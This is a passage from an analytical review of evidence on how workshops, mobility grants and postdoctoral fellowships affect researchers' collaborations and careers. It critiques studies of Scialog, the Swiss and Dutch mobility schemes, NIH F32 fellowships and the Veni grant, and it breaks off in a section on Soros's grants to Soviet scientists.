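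Professional associations in philosophy and economics have since copied the programme. Their versions accept every eligible applicant, so there are no rejected eligible applicants to compare with the participants.

### Would it work for doctoral students?

The CeMENT women were already well established compared with most people who receive short awards. Almost nine in ten had taken an academic job after the PhD, and at the time of the interim study more than nine in ten planned to be in academia ten years later. They all faced a tenure decision, and their mentors had earned tenure and could explain how.

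Doctoral students have less definite choices to make, such as whether to finish, whether to look for a postdoc and what to work on. Many have no finished paper for a group to discuss. Advice on publishing and an hour of criticism from people outside the department would probably still help them, but there is much less reason to expect the results on tenure to carry over. Students are also more often undecided about a research career, so a workshop could more easily change their plans, for better or worse. And the trial covered only women in one discipline, where researchers usually work with a few co-authors rather than in a large laboratory.

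### One evening in the same room

The CeMENT trial compared a full programme with no programme. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a much smaller intervention, putting two scientists in the same room for 90 minutes, makes them more likely to work together.

Harvard offered its life scientists up to $800,000 in small grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Each application needed at least two people, at least one of whom had to have attended one of three identical evening sessions in early 2012. The researchers randomly assigned the 402 participants to four rooms a night, with 28 to 43 people in each. Everyone had a poster in the same format, describing a question, why it mattered and what the project needed. Half the room stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the others walked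 around, and then they swapped. Afterwards the organisers sent everyone the posters and contact details from all three nights, so that participants could also approach people they had not met.

About 26,600 pairs of scientists attended on the same night, and 52 of those pairs later applied for a grant together. The rate was 0.16% for pairs in different rooms and 0.28% for pairs in the same room, an increase of 75%. The paper gives a confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, which looks slightly too favourable because the main regression is significant only at the 10% level, so its 95% interval includes zero.

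Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would have done so without the shared session, so an evening of some 400 people's time produced about eight extra pairs. Two-thirds of the applications included only one person who had attended, so most applicants found their partners elsewhere. Reviewers gave applications from same-room pairs about the same scores as the others.

The effect of sharing a room came from scientists who already had a lot in common. Of the 19 same-room pairs, 11 worked in the same clinical area, such as oncology, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms. Sharing a room made no difference for people in different clinical areas. It also gave no extra benefit to pairs of imaging specialists and doctors who knew the medical problems, the groups Harvard had hoped to bring together.

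*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020), a later study of the same event, reached a different conclusion about who benefits. It followed participants' publications for six years and used electronic badges to record who had talked to whom. Pairs with some shared interests wrote 1.2 more papers together after an encounter, while pairs from the same field wrote about one fewer. Same-field pairs who had talked also cited each other several times less, which the researchers attributed to competition.

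A typical introduction can't have produced the 1.2 papers, since fewer than one in 300 pairs from the same room even applied for a grant together. The figure is better evidence of which pairs gain than of how much they gain. The two studies may also be compatible, because two people from the same specialty can put together a grant application in four weeks, while a partnership across specialties needs longer to produce anything. Lane and colleagues found that having knowledge in common mattered more for near-term collaborations than for long-term ones.

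Participants in the Harvard study were also more senior than most recipients of short awards. About 73% held faculty posts, and two postdocs could not apply for one of the main grants without a faculty member to lead the team.

### Small groups chosen by an algorithm

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), a non-profit American funder, runs a series of small meetings called Scialog. Each one brings together roughly 50 to 70 scientists, mostly early-career faculty, for three days to discuss a topic that crosses disciplines. An algorithm assigns them to discussion groups of about ten and to smaller groups of three or four, taking account of who already knows whom, their interests and their backgrounds. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and write proposals for seed money, and RCSA funds between 17% and 33% of them.

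*Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) covers four of these meetings, with 254 participants and 4,897 possible pairs. Pairs whose assigned schedules gave them more time together had more than eight times the odds of ending up on the same proposal.

This is far larger than the 75% that Boudreau and colleagues found, and the setting probably explains much of the difference. A Scialog group has three or four members instead of 30 or 40, and almost everyone joins a proposal (88% of participants at in-person meetings). Assigned groups therefore mostly determine whom a person teams up with, and may do little to change whether that person teams up at all. The outcome is also a proposal written at the same meeting, which is much easier to produce than a paper two years later.

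The algorithm that assigns people to groups considers their interests, so it might seat likely partners together. However, it produces many acceptable schedules for each meeting, and the organisers use only one. Researchers can therefore compare pairs who shared a group with pairs who would have shared one under a different schedule. The earlier Scialog studies used this comparison to argue that the time together caused the collaborations.

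Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, looked at teams of three instead of pairs. They counted 52 such teams at the first meetings of four Scialog series, out of nearly 114,000 possible trios. They then divided the length of each session by the number of people in it, on the assumption that everyone speaks for an equal time. Half an hour in a group of three and an hour and a half in a group of nine both count as ten minutes. Their model is

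log-odds of a joint proposal = −9.9 + 0.31A + 0.26B + 0.19C + 0.086D,

where A is the minutes that all three spent together. The other terms cover time in separate sessions, with B for trios in which all three pairs met, C for two pairs and D for one. According to the model, a trio with no contact has about a one in 20,000 chance of forming a team. Ten minutes of A multiply the odds by 22, to about one in 900. Ten minutes of B multiply them by about 13, and ten minutes of D by only 2.4.

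The paper describes this as a correlation and doesn't use the alternative schedules to check it. If the pattern is causal, an organiser who wants a team of three should put all three people in one small group rather than rely on one of them to introduce the other two.

### The same meeting online

RCSA moved Scialog online in 2020, which allowed a more direct comparison with in-person meetings than the conference studies could offer. According to RCSA, the resulting study, which its staff co-wrote, covered five online and four in-person meetings with 573 participants. Time together in an assigned group had a similar effect on team formation in both settings. But the online meetings were about half as effective at building a community, and 80% of their participants submitted a proposal, compared with 88% in person.

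RCSA's staff think assigned groups mattered more online because people had few other ways to meet. They tried to recreate informal conversation with a virtual happy hour, but participants were tired after a day of video calls and fewer of them came. The online meetings were also a day shorter, covered different topics and took place during a pandemic, so the format may not explain all of the difference. An online meeting with well-planned small groups may be good enough for a funder that wants applicants to form project teams, but it looks like a worse choice for one that wants newcomers to feel part of a field.

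### Five days with no wider network

A longer workshop does not necessarily have a larger effect. In *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023) tested a five-day residential workshop for early-career medical researchers at American institutions. The workshop, called an Innovation Lab, brings together people from different disciplines to work on one problem. The two labs in the trial covered opioid misuse and lasting lifestyle changes. Participants spent three days trying out ideas and partners, and were encouraged to keep switching. They then spent two days writing a proposal with advice from senior mentors.

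The organisers rated 107 applicants, excluded the weakest, divided 95 of them into two balanced groups and chose one group at random to attend. The labs produced 12 new teams, seven of which later won a few thousand dollars of pilot money from the organisers. Right after the lab, 86% of the participants who replied expected it to have a positive impact on their work, so a funder relying only on these early results would have judged the programme a success.

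The comparison with the control group was much less encouraging. Hawk and colleagues counted each person's co-authors in the 18 months before and after the lab, leaving a three-month gap on either side. The number rose by about the same amount in both groups. Attendees reported submitting more grant applications than the control group in the following year, but that result depends on counting people who did not reply as having submitted none. This lowers the control group's total more, because more of them had stopped replying. Among the 54 people with complete data, the difference was not significant. Attendees' opinion of the lab also declined over the year.

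Hawk and colleagues suggest that the new teams needed more support after the five days, such as substantial funding to carry on. The follow-up at 21 months may also have been too early. Blau and colleagues would also have reported little effect on CeMENT participants if they had stopped after one year. With 95 people, the trial could detect medium-sized effects at best, so a modest gain in co-authors remains possible.

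Organisers who plan a lottery may have trouble recruiting. In one case, the application began with a consent form explaining that even highly qualified people might not get a place, and more than half of those who started gave up at that point.

### Designing the contact

None of these programmes lasted longer than five days, so they offer only indirect guidance on a summer school of several weeks. A summer school gives students time to learn a method or finish a piece of work, which they can't do in two days. It also takes up much of their summer, and the students willing to give that up may already be the most committed.

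Small groups chosen in advance have the strongest support of any design feature. Boudreau and colleagues found that having neighbouring posters in a room of 30 to 40 people made no detectable difference. In Scialog, where groups had three or four members, contact was much more strongly linked to new teams. An organiser with 40 participants can therefore spend most of the schedule on groups of about four and change the membership between sessions. Grouping people with some shared interests seems sensible, but filling a table with direct competitors does not, if Lane and colleagues are right about citations. RCSA now tells participants beforehand whom they will meet, so that they can read each other's work.

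The case for repeated contact is weaker, because no trial here varied what happened after the workshop. It rests on the accounts of CeMENT's active groups and on the way the Innovation Lab's teams seem to have faded without support. Still, follow-up takes little effort. The active CeMENT groups typically had one member start an e-mail thread on a fixed day each month. An organiser could assign that job in a random half of the groups and learn within a few years whether it helps.

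CeMENT included mentors from outside participants' departments from the beginning, but the trial can't separate their effect from that of the papers, panels and peers. There are still two good reasons to include them. Participants can tell an outside mentor about a weak draft or a bad year without affecting their tenure case, because the mentor won't vote on it. The best CeMENT mentors also introduced junior women to senior colleagues and arranged seminar invitations for them. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to doctoral students, who often depend on a single supervisor for advice, money and references.

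## Paying for a stay at another institution

A mobility grant can last for months or years, long enough for the recipient to finish a project with people at the host institution, whereas a workshop lasts only a few days. Mobility grants also cost far more. Winners in the Swiss scheme described below had asked for about CHF 120,000 each.

Funders in Switzerland and the Netherlands have given researchers access to their records on both winners and refused applicants, so there are two good estimates of what these grants change. Both use regression discontinuity at the funding line. In Switzerland, the grant seems to have changed whom recipients wrote with and where they published. In the Netherlands, researchers found no significant effect on any outcome in their main analysis.

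### Swiss postdocs abroad

The Swiss National Science Foundation's Advanced Postdoc.Mobility fellowships pay for up to three years at a foreign institution of the applicant's choice. Applicants need a PhD and at least a year of postdoctoral research. In *Money to move*, Baruffaldi, Marino and Visentin (2020) followed 1,132 people who applied between 2003 and 2011. On average, they were 34 and had published about seven papers. About 70% of them won a fellowship.

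The foundation graded applications on a seven-step scale and usually funded those with a B or better. There were exceptions, because some rounds had unusually many or few applicants for the money available. About 11% of applicants one grade below the line won anyway, and 22% of those with a B did not. The researchers therefore used a version of the method called *fuzzy regression discontinuity*, which divides one jump by another:

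effect of the grant = jump in the outcome at the line ÷ jump in the chance of winning at the line.

Reaching the funding line raised the chance of winning a grant by 68.5 percentage points and the chance of being abroad in the first year by 32.4 points. Winning the grant therefore raised the chance of being abroad that year by about 47 points (32.4 divided by 0.685).

That is a large effect, but 46% of all refused applicants also went abroad in the first year with other funding. Near the funding cutoff, the foundation funded about two people for each additional person who went abroad, at a cost of roughly CHF 250,000 per additional person.

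The effect on where people lived faded with time. Winners were 24 percentage points more likely to be abroad in the fifth year and 7 points more likely in the seventh. Baruffaldi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the grant does not cause permanent emigration, but the interval for the seventh year runs from −21 to +35 points, so a lasting effect is still possible.

Winners published in more prominent journals. The average impact factor of those journals, a measure of how often other papers cite them, rose by 1.37 points against a sample average of 3.70. Some of this gain could have come from joining a famous laboratory and appearing on its papers. When the researchers left out every paper with an author in the host city, the gain was smaller and only weakly significant.

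Winners also seem to have found more new co-authors, though the size of this effect is uncertain. The estimated effect is a 20.7-point increase in the share of a person's co-authors who first appeared after the grant began, but the raw averages are 43% for winners and 40% for refused applicants. Most of the estimate comes from the slope of the fitted lines. Among refused applicants, those with better grades tended to have a smaller share of new co-authors, so the line predicts a low share for someone refused right at the cutoff, which widens the estimated gap. Comparing only people with the two grades nearest the cutoff gives a gain of eight points, or about 12 after allowing for the exceptions. Seven grades are too few to show which figure is closer to the true effect.

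A funder building a new field would want to know whether a stay changes what people work on. Self-citations average 3% of all references, and winners' share was 2.4 percentage points lower after the grant. Baruffaldi and colleagues take this as a sign of new projects, but it might also come from new co-authors adding their own references.

Winners did not change field. They published in 1.5 new subject categories on average, compared with 1.6 for refused applicants, in a classification fine enough to separate biochemistry from biophysics. Changing field is difficult, and the scheme did not require it, since applicants chose their own projects and hosts. A grant that paid only for stays on one topic might lead more researchers to change field.

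### Did first-time movers gain most?

The gain in new co-authors was 35 points for people without an earlier mobility grant from the foundation, but only two points for people who had one. Baruffaldi and colleagues argue from this that moving matters more than money. They add that the grant usually paid less than a comparable Swiss job and came with little or no research budget.

This is plausible, but the subgroup evidence is weak. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about −7 to +74 points, and the gain in journal impact factor was almost identical in both (1.26 and 1.24). The foundation also seems to have favoured people who hadn't yet had a mobility grant. Applicants just above the line were 17 points less likely to have had one than those just below it. The researchers adjusted for this, but the two sides of the line were not perfectly alike.

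Results for subgroups can be unstable, as an earlier evaluation of the same scheme shows. EPFL's *Advanced Postdoc.Mobility fellowships (SNSF)* (2015), a policy brief from a Swiss technical university, covered 569 applicants. It reported that the grant improved first-time movers' chances of becoming professors. The 2020 study had twice as many applicants and estimated the effect for first-time movers at −16 points, with an interval from −47 to +16.

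### Dutch researchers straight after the PhD

The Dutch Research Council's Rubicon grant pays for up to two years abroad, and people must apply within a year of finishing the PhD. *Getting off to a flying start?* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) uses records on 2,292 applicants from 2005 to 2013, of whom 697 won. The records include only applicants whom a committee had scored as good enough to fund. The council funded them in ranked order until the money ran out, which happened in 74 of 75 competitions, so applicants just below the cutoff were refused only for lack of money.

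This setting is cleaner than the Swiss one. Nobody could know in advance where the money would run out, so it was almost impossible to move a favoured applicant above the funding cutoff.

The main analysis covers 873 people who planned to go abroad and ranked within four places of the funding cutoff. To measure retention, Non and colleagues counted people as having stopped publishing if their last paper came out less than five years after the year they applied. By this measure, 14% of the refused applicants stopped publishing, compared with 6% of the funded ones.

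The eight-point gap includes some selection effect, because the winners were the higher-ranked applicants. Fitting a line on each side of the cutoff reduces it to 5.7 points, with a standard error of 4.3. The 95% interval is

−5.7 ± 1.96 × 4.3 = −14.1 to +2.7 points.

The best single estimate is that the grant halved the share of researchers who stopped publishing, from about 12% to about 6%. The confidence interval includes zero, so Non and colleagues report no significant effect on leaving academia, but this doesn't show that the grant had no effect. With a standard error of 4.3 points, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 12 points or more. Since only about 12% of rejected applicants at the funding cutoff stopped publishing, the grant would have had to eliminate dropout for the study to be likely to detect an effect.

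The estimate shrinks to 0.8 points, with an interval from −9.0 to +7.4, when the researchers control for gender, discipline and earlier publications. But this analysis also leaves out 77 people, mostly those who had no publications to score when they applied. The drop from 5.7 to 0.8 could come from the controls, the loss of those 77 people, or chance.

Non and colleagues also tried a wider sample, with six ranks on each side of the line instead of four. Without controls, the grant then reduced the share who stopped publishing by 6.5 points (p = 0.003). This estimate looks too precise. The p value implies a standard error of about 2.2 points, half that of the main sample. Halving a standard error usually takes about four times as many people, and the wider sample could include fewer than twice as many. The matching estimate with controls, −0.8 points with a p value of 0.052, is even harder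 to reconcile with the other results and may be a misprint. The wider sample offers only weak support for an effect on retention.

Even if dropout really fell, the funding might only have delayed it. Someone with two years of paid research will often still be publishing the results a couple of years later, close to the five-year limit. The researchers also checked who had published anything after 2017, which for the earliest applicants was more than 12 years after applying. Funded applicants were 4.8 percentage points less likely to have done so (interval −16.0 to +6.4), but 2.8 points more likely in the wider sample. Neither difference was significant.

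Two features of the data could bias the results. The researchers dropped 59 winners who turned the grant down, some of them probably because they had a better offer. Refused applicants with equally good offers stayed in the comparison, which would make the grant look slightly worse than it was. The researchers also could not match 12% of refused applicants and 5% of winners to a publication record, and some of these people had probably left research. This is less of a concern because the share of missing records did not jump at the funding line.

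### Comparing the two results

The table shows the main estimates for both grants. The intervals come from the papers' standard errors, and journal standing is given as a percentage of each study's average.

| Outcome | Swiss grant | Rubicon grant |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad in first year | +47 points (+27 to +68) | No data |
| Abroad in fifth year | +24 points (−1 to +50) | No data |
| Papers in five years | +3.8 (−1.5 to +9.2) | +1.1 (−1.0 to +3.2) |
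| Journal standing | +37% (+7% to +67%) | −3% (−17% to +11%) |
| New co-authors | +21 points in their share (+6 to +36) | −0.1 in their number (−6.7 to +6.5) |
| Professor in fifth year | −7 points (−23 to +9) | No data |
| Left research | +5 points moved to industry (−6 to +16) | −6 points stopped publishing (−14 to +3) |

The Swiss and Dutch results are closer than the studies' summaries suggest. Neither study found a significant effect on the number of papers, and an effect of 7% to 11% on journal standing would fit both intervals. The effects on co-authors are harder to compare because the Swiss study used a share and the Dutch study a count. By a rough conversion, the low end of the Swiss interval is about 25% more new co-authors, and the central estimate is more than twice as many. When Non and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the number of new co-authors, the Dutch interval ran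 from 17% fewer to 35% more. A modest gain in both countries is therefore possible, but the Dutch data are hard to reconcile with the central Swiss estimate.

Some of the remaining difference may come from how the researchers measured journal standing. Non and colleagues compared each journal with others in its field, whereas Baruffaldi and colleagues used the raw impact factor. Impact factors are far higher in biology than in mathematics, so a stay that moved someone's work slightly towards a heavily cited specialty would count as a gain in the Swiss study but not in the Dutch one. Baruffaldi and colleagues did compare people within the same committee and round, but this removes only the broadest differences between fields.

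Non and colleagues suggest that career stage and length of stay also matter. Rubicon winners go abroad for their first job after the PhD and have to start looking for the next one within months of arriving. Swiss winners already have postdoctoral experience and may get a third year. But the average Swiss applicant asked for only 25 months, about the Rubicon maximum, so length probably explains little.

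The effect of career stage is harder to judge. If a first move brings the largest gains, as the Swiss researchers argue, Rubicon should have worked better, because most of its applicants were probably making their first long move. But people a few years past the PhD may make better use of new contacts, since they have finished work and established skills to offer.

The most convincing explanation is that refused applicants in the Netherlands had better alternatives. The Swiss foundation funded about 70% of its applicants, so those who only just won funding were among the weaker candidates. The Dutch council funded only 30% of people its committees had already approved, so even those who just missed out were strong candidates and may easily have found another postdoc. Non and colleagues think this is likely, but they had no data on where anyone worked after applying. If most refused applicants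 went abroad anyway, the Dutch study compares two groups that both moved, and its results show little about the effect of moving.

Research on another kind of grant also suggests that alternatives matter. The EU's Marie Curie Career Integration Grants were for experienced researchers settling in a European country, often after working elsewhere. A 2025 paper by Seeber and colleagues in *Quantitative Science Studies* compared winners and losers from three calls between 2011 and 2013. According to *Does a career grant actually stop brain drain?* (2026), a blog post about the study, winners were 9.4% more likely to settle long term at the host institution and 8.2% more likely to settle in the host country.

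The association was strongest for people with the fewest other options, including those without a tenured post and those moving to lower-ranked institutions. Winning was not associated with getting tenure or publishing more. The comparison isn't limited to applicants just above and below the funding cutoff, so some of the difference may come from how winners were selected. The pattern still makes sense, because a grant makes a difference only to people who couldn't have carried out their plans without it.

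Few applicants in either study were likely to leave research, which limits the studies' use to a funder interested in retention. In the Swiss sample, 94% stayed in academia, and in the Dutch sample, 86% of the refused applicants near the funding line were still publishing five years later. Neither study shows how a stay abroad would affect people who are undecided about a research career, and a new field may need to recruit many such people.

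### Stays of three months to a year

Good evidence on shorter stays is scarcer. Poland's Bekker Programme pays for visits of three to 12 months. Ploszaj (2025), in *A mixed-methods evaluation of a Polish international researcher mobility grant scheme*, studied all 152 winners of its first call, in 2018. Many were past the early stage of their careers. Their ages ranged from 28 to 64 and averaged 37.5.

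Of the 140 winners who submitted a final report, 138 had published or drafted a paper as a result of the stay, nearly 96% thought they would probably keep working with their hosts, and 72% had prepared new grant applications. Only 7% mentioned a promotion or another concrete career step.

Their publication records, however, did not clearly improve. Ploszaj had no data on rejected applicants, so he used an *interrupted time series*, which compares results after the award with the trend projected from before it. Winners published an average of 3.4 papers a year over the decade he studied. The estimated change after the award was −0.07 papers a year, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.40. Citations did not change significantly either.

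Yet the winners credited the programme in 347 papers. Ploszaj suggests that these mostly replaced papers they would have written anyway. This is a good reason not to judge a grant by the number of papers that acknowledge it.

Papers with foreign co-authors increased by 0.063 a year, against an average of about 0.3, when credit for each paper was divided among its authors. This was the only statistically significant result among eight outcomes, and it was barely significant (the confidence interval starts at 0.002). The increase was not significant when each paper counted in full. In separate analyses, it was significant for younger winners and for those who were already productive, but not for older or less productive ones.

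Ploszaj argues that the lack of a comparison group matters less when a study finds no effect, because a real effect could have been hidden only if similar people without the grant had fallen below their earlier trend. That may well have happened, since the pandemic began in the second year after the award, closing laboratories and stopping most travel. People also tend to apply for grants when their work is going well, so projecting their earlier growth may overestimate what they would have produced without the grant. The results suggest that the winners' reports were too optimistic but can't show that the grants had no effect on output.

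### Visits of a few weeks, and doctoral students

The wider literature looks more encouraging, though less so on jobs and pay. Netz, Hampel and Aman (2020), in *What effects does international mobility have on scientists' careers?*, reviewed 96 studies published between 1994 and 2019. Going abroad had a positive effect on international networks in 40 of 47 studies, on the impact of people's work in 15 of 23, and on productivity in 19 of 34. Fourteen of 26 studies of jobs and pay found a positive effect, but few of these effects remained significant after controls. Studies of permanent posts mostly found no effect or a negative one.

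These counts give equal weight to strong and weak studies, and 43 of the 96 had no comparison group of people who stayed at home. Few of the others dealt with the selection effect. It probably distorts the results on networks most, because a researcher who already knows someone abroad is more likely to get an invitation.

Only nine of the 96 studies looked at stays of under three months. Netz and colleagues found some evidence that short stays do more than long ones for productivity. They also found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that short stays do more for citations and that stays of over a year are more likely to pass knowledge on to companies. The people who make short visits may also differ from those who make long ones. Established researchers can often finish a specific task in a month, and they would have published more anyway.

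Going away can also have drawbacks. Some researchers told interviewers that they had trouble keeping up their contacts at home or using what they had learned once they returned. Collaborations with former hosts also tend to fade.

Contacts at home seem to matter a lot in China. Li and Tang (2019), in *When international mobility meets local connections*, studied the CVs of 1,447 Chang Jiang Scholars, who hold a prestigious national title. Those with local connections had advanced faster. Scholars who had returned from abroad, including those who had only trained or made research visits there, took longer to obtain national titles than those who had stayed. Everyone in the data had eventually won a title, so the study can't show whether going abroad helped people win one at all.

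*International Student Mobility and the Obtainment of Elite Academic Positions* (2025) notes that many doctoral students make short research visits abroad. The Swiss and Dutch grants were open only to people who had finished the PhD, so their results are only indirect evidence about students. Students have fewer contacts than postdocs, so a visit might do more to widen their networks, but they are also less likely to have the skills to contribute much to another laboratory in six weeks.

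The length of the stays is a bigger problem. The best studies cover stays of up to two or three years, so any conclusion about visits of a few weeks is an extrapolation. The effects are unlikely to shrink in proportion to the time spent. A short visit might bring much of the benefit of a long one if a month is enough to learn a technique or start a collaboration, but almost none if new co-authors come mostly from the daily contact of a second year. Neither the Swiss nor the Dutch researchers compared stays of different lengths at the funding line.

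The main argument for short visits is that they are cheap. The Company of Biologists pays up to £3,000 for one, so a funder could fund a few dozen visits for the price of one Swiss fellowship. Each visit would need only a small fraction of the fellowship's effect to be as good a use of money. But a visit's effect could be close to zero, especially if the visitor and host were already working together and one of them would have paid for them to meet anyway.

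Funders could learn more about this cheaply, because applicants for a visit normally name the host they want to work with. Three years after the decision, a funder could look at applicants near the funding line and compare the share of winners who had written a paper with their named host with the share of refused applicants who had.

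## Paying for a year or more of research

A grant for a stay abroad pays for both a move and a salary. Many fellowships pay only the salary, and the recipient may stay in the same city or even the same laboratory. For a new PhD graduate, the salary seems to matter most, since people who can't find a paid research job usually have to leave research. But a fellowship keeps someone in research only if nobody else would have paid them to do research.

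### American postdoctoral fellowships

The NIH's individual postdoctoral fellowship, called the F32, pays a new PhD to carry out a project they designed in a mentor's laboratory, usually for about two years. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied every application from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. They found that a fellowship led to about one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 20%, which implies roughly five papers without a fellowship. An ordinary regression and a regression discontinuity gave similar estimates.

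An extra paper doesn't show that a fellowship kept anyone in research. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that question by checking whether applicants later ran their own NIH-funded projects. It covered 27,580 people who applied for the F32 between 1996 and 2008, and followed them until 2015. The main outcome was winning an R01, the NIH's most prestigious grant for independent researchers, at least four years after the fellowship application.

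Heggeness and colleagues decided against regression discontinuity after interviewing staff at four NIH institutes. Outside reviewers score each F32 application, but staff then reread the best-scored ones and weigh them against the institute's priorities, and a director makes the final choice. About 12% of applicants received a decision that didn't match their place in the ranking, and in some rounds the share reached 21%. Heggeness and colleagues conclude that the F32 has no real cutoff, and that Jacob and Lefgren's design was therefore the wrong one.

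That conclusion seems too strong. The Swiss mobility scheme had exceptions at a similar rate, and the fuzzy version of the method can handle them because it needs only a sharp rise in the chance of winning at the cutoff. But Jacob and Lefgren set one cutoff per institute per year, even though institutes make decisions several times a year, so their cutoff was probably imprecise.

Heggeness and colleagues used matching instead. For each winner, they looked for a refused applicant with similar characteristics and compared what happened to the two. After dropping the weakest applications and a few small institutes, they had 9,276 winners and 5,000 refused applicants. The table shows the difference between the groups in percentage points, with intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

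| Comparison | Any later NIH research grant | R01 or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +10.1 | +8.2 |
| Matched on review score | +4.0 (+2.2 to +5.8) | +2.6 (+1.0 to +4.2) |
| Matched on score, institute, round and personal details | +6.3 (+4.3 to +8.3) | +4.6 (+2.8 to +6.4) |
| Matched on score, better-balanced sample | +1.5 (−0.7 to +3.7) | +1.0 (−1.0 to +3.0) |
| Matched on everything, better-balanced sample | +6.3 (+4.1 to +8.5) | +5.1 (+3.1 to +7.1) |

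The paper's headline ranges, 4.0 to 6.3 points for any grant and 2.6 to 4.6 for an R01, come from the upper half of the table and leave out the two smallest estimates, which are not statistically significant. The estimates also grow as the researchers match on more characteristics, which is odd because controlling for more differences usually shrinks the gap between winners and losers. One likely reason is that matching on thirty characteristics at once loosens the match on each one, so some winners may have been paired with rejected applicants who had clearly worse scores.

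Heggeness and colleagues' earlier working paper, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (2018), reported larger gains, of 6.3 to 8.2 points for any grant and 4.6 to 6.1 for an R01. The highest estimate in each range came from a matching method that couldn't use the review score, which shows how much accounting for the score matters.

Matching also assumes that a winner and a refused applicant with the same score are alike in everything else that affects their careers. Heggeness and colleagues argue that this is reasonable, since all the applicants are strong and have a mentor's backing. But by their own description of the process, an applicant whose subject suits an institute's priorities is more likely to win a fellowship there. That applicant is probably also more likely to win a research grant there ten years later, which would produce a gap in their careers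 even if the fellowship did nothing.

Winners later received more NIH research grants than refused applicants because they applied more often. Winners sent an average of 2.75 applications each and won 0.59 grants, while refused applicants sent 1.70 and won 0.37, so the success rate was about 21 or 22% in both groups. After matching, winners were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to apply at least once. Heggeness and colleagues suggest that writing a fellowship proposal teaches people to write later ones. This may be true, but it can't explain a difference between the groups, because the refused applicants had written proposals too.

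A two-year fellowship costs about $120,000. By the headline estimates, 100 fellowships cost $12 million and add between 2.6 and 4.6 R01 holders, or $2.6 million to $4.6 million each. The net cost to the NIH is lower, because many refused applicants take a postdoc on a mentor's grant or a training grant that the NIH also pays for. The benefit may be smaller too, because the NIH has a limited budget for R01s and some of the extra grants to former fellows probably displaced grants to other people. Researchers who leave for a company laboratory or work on foundation money also count as having dropped out in these records.

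### The Dutch Veni grant

The Dutch Research Council's Veni grant pays for about three years of research by people who have recently finished a PhD. Winners and losers can both apply some years later for a larger grant, the Vidi. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared Veni applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers.

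Winners were 2.5 times as likely as non-winners to get a follow-up grant, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), a University of Amsterdam press release about the study. The release's chart counts only money from the Dutch council and the European Research Council, so it understates the support of researchers who relied on a university salary or a charity's grant.

Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often for the next grant, which fits the American records. The refusal may have persuaded them that they had no chance, or they may have taken jobs where they no longer needed grants. The Veni may also have helped winners with the next panel, which would see it on their CVs. In that case the award changes who gets the next grant without changing how many researchers the country has. A funder that looks only at its winners' careers could then be pleased with gains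 that came largely at other applicants' expense.

Gerritsen, van der Wiel and Plug (2013), in *Up or out?*, looked at jobs instead of grants. They studied the wider scheme that includes the Veni, using reviewers' scores for a regression discontinuity. They found that a grant raises the chance of a successful career in science, but that winners were ten percentage points less likely to have a permanent contract six years after applying.

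Some of the refused applicants had left academia for sectors where permanent contracts are more common, but this doesn't explain the whole difference in job security, because Gerritsen and colleagues found the same pattern among applicants who stayed in academia. Perhaps a refused applicant settles for a permanent post with a lot of teaching, while a winner spends three years on research and then competes for a better one. If so, the difference might disappear or reverse after ten years. A funder would conclude that the grant did harm if it measured job security at six years, but that the grant helped if it measured later grants.

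### Near-miss applicants who stayed

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won an R01 with others who narrowly missed one. The near-miss applicants were over ten percentage points more likely to disappear permanently from the NIH system. Those who remained went on to write papers with more impact than the narrow winners did, which seems to contradict the case for funding.

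The two groups may no longer have been comparable once some people had left. Suppose each group starts with 100 people, and 20 in each will write a highly cited paper whatever happens. If 12 of the other 80 near-miss applicants give up, then 20 of the remaining 88 succeed, or 23%, compared with 20% of the winners, even though being refused funding improved nobody's work.

Wang, Jones and Wang dealt with this by removing the worst-performing narrow winners until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion, and then comparing the rest. In the example, removing the 12 weakest winners leaves 20 successes out of 88 in both groups, and the apparent advantage disappears. In the real data, the near-miss applicants stayed ahead. The test is demanding because it assumes that everyone who left because of a refusal would have been among the weakest, when some of them were surely good. The result makes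 a purely statistical explanation unlikely, but it doesn't show why the survivors did better. They may have worked harder, rethought their projects or moved to stronger collaborators.

Even if refusal improves the researchers who stay in research, that is little comfort to a funder building a field, because the funder also loses those who leave. The R01 is also a grant for people ready to run a laboratory, and someone seeking a first fellowship has less to fall back on if refused.

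### $500 for Soviet scientists

All of these studies come from rich countries with many sources of research money. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of scientists there lost most of their pay within a couple of years. Some received as little as $7 a month, and others went unpaid for long periods. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for them and set up the International Science Foundation to spend it.

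The foundation's first programme gave $500, roughly a year's salary, to each scientist who applied and met its conditions. The foundation wanted to pay people within months, so it skipped peer review and instead required at least three papers since 1988 in international journals or in a list of leading Soviet ones. Applicants also had to declare that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992 and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. Nobody checked how recipients used the money, and many spent it on living costs.

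*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) uses the publication rule to estimate the effects of the grants, which reached more than 28,000 scientists across the full programme. It compares people by the date of the earliest of their three most recent papers. Comparing people with two papers to people with three would be a poor test, since a third paper is a big difference when the total is so small. For example, two physicists in Moscow might each have published two papers in 1992. If one published another paper in 1988 and the other in 1987, only the first qualified. The two are probably much alike, and neither could have known in 1987 that the date would matter.

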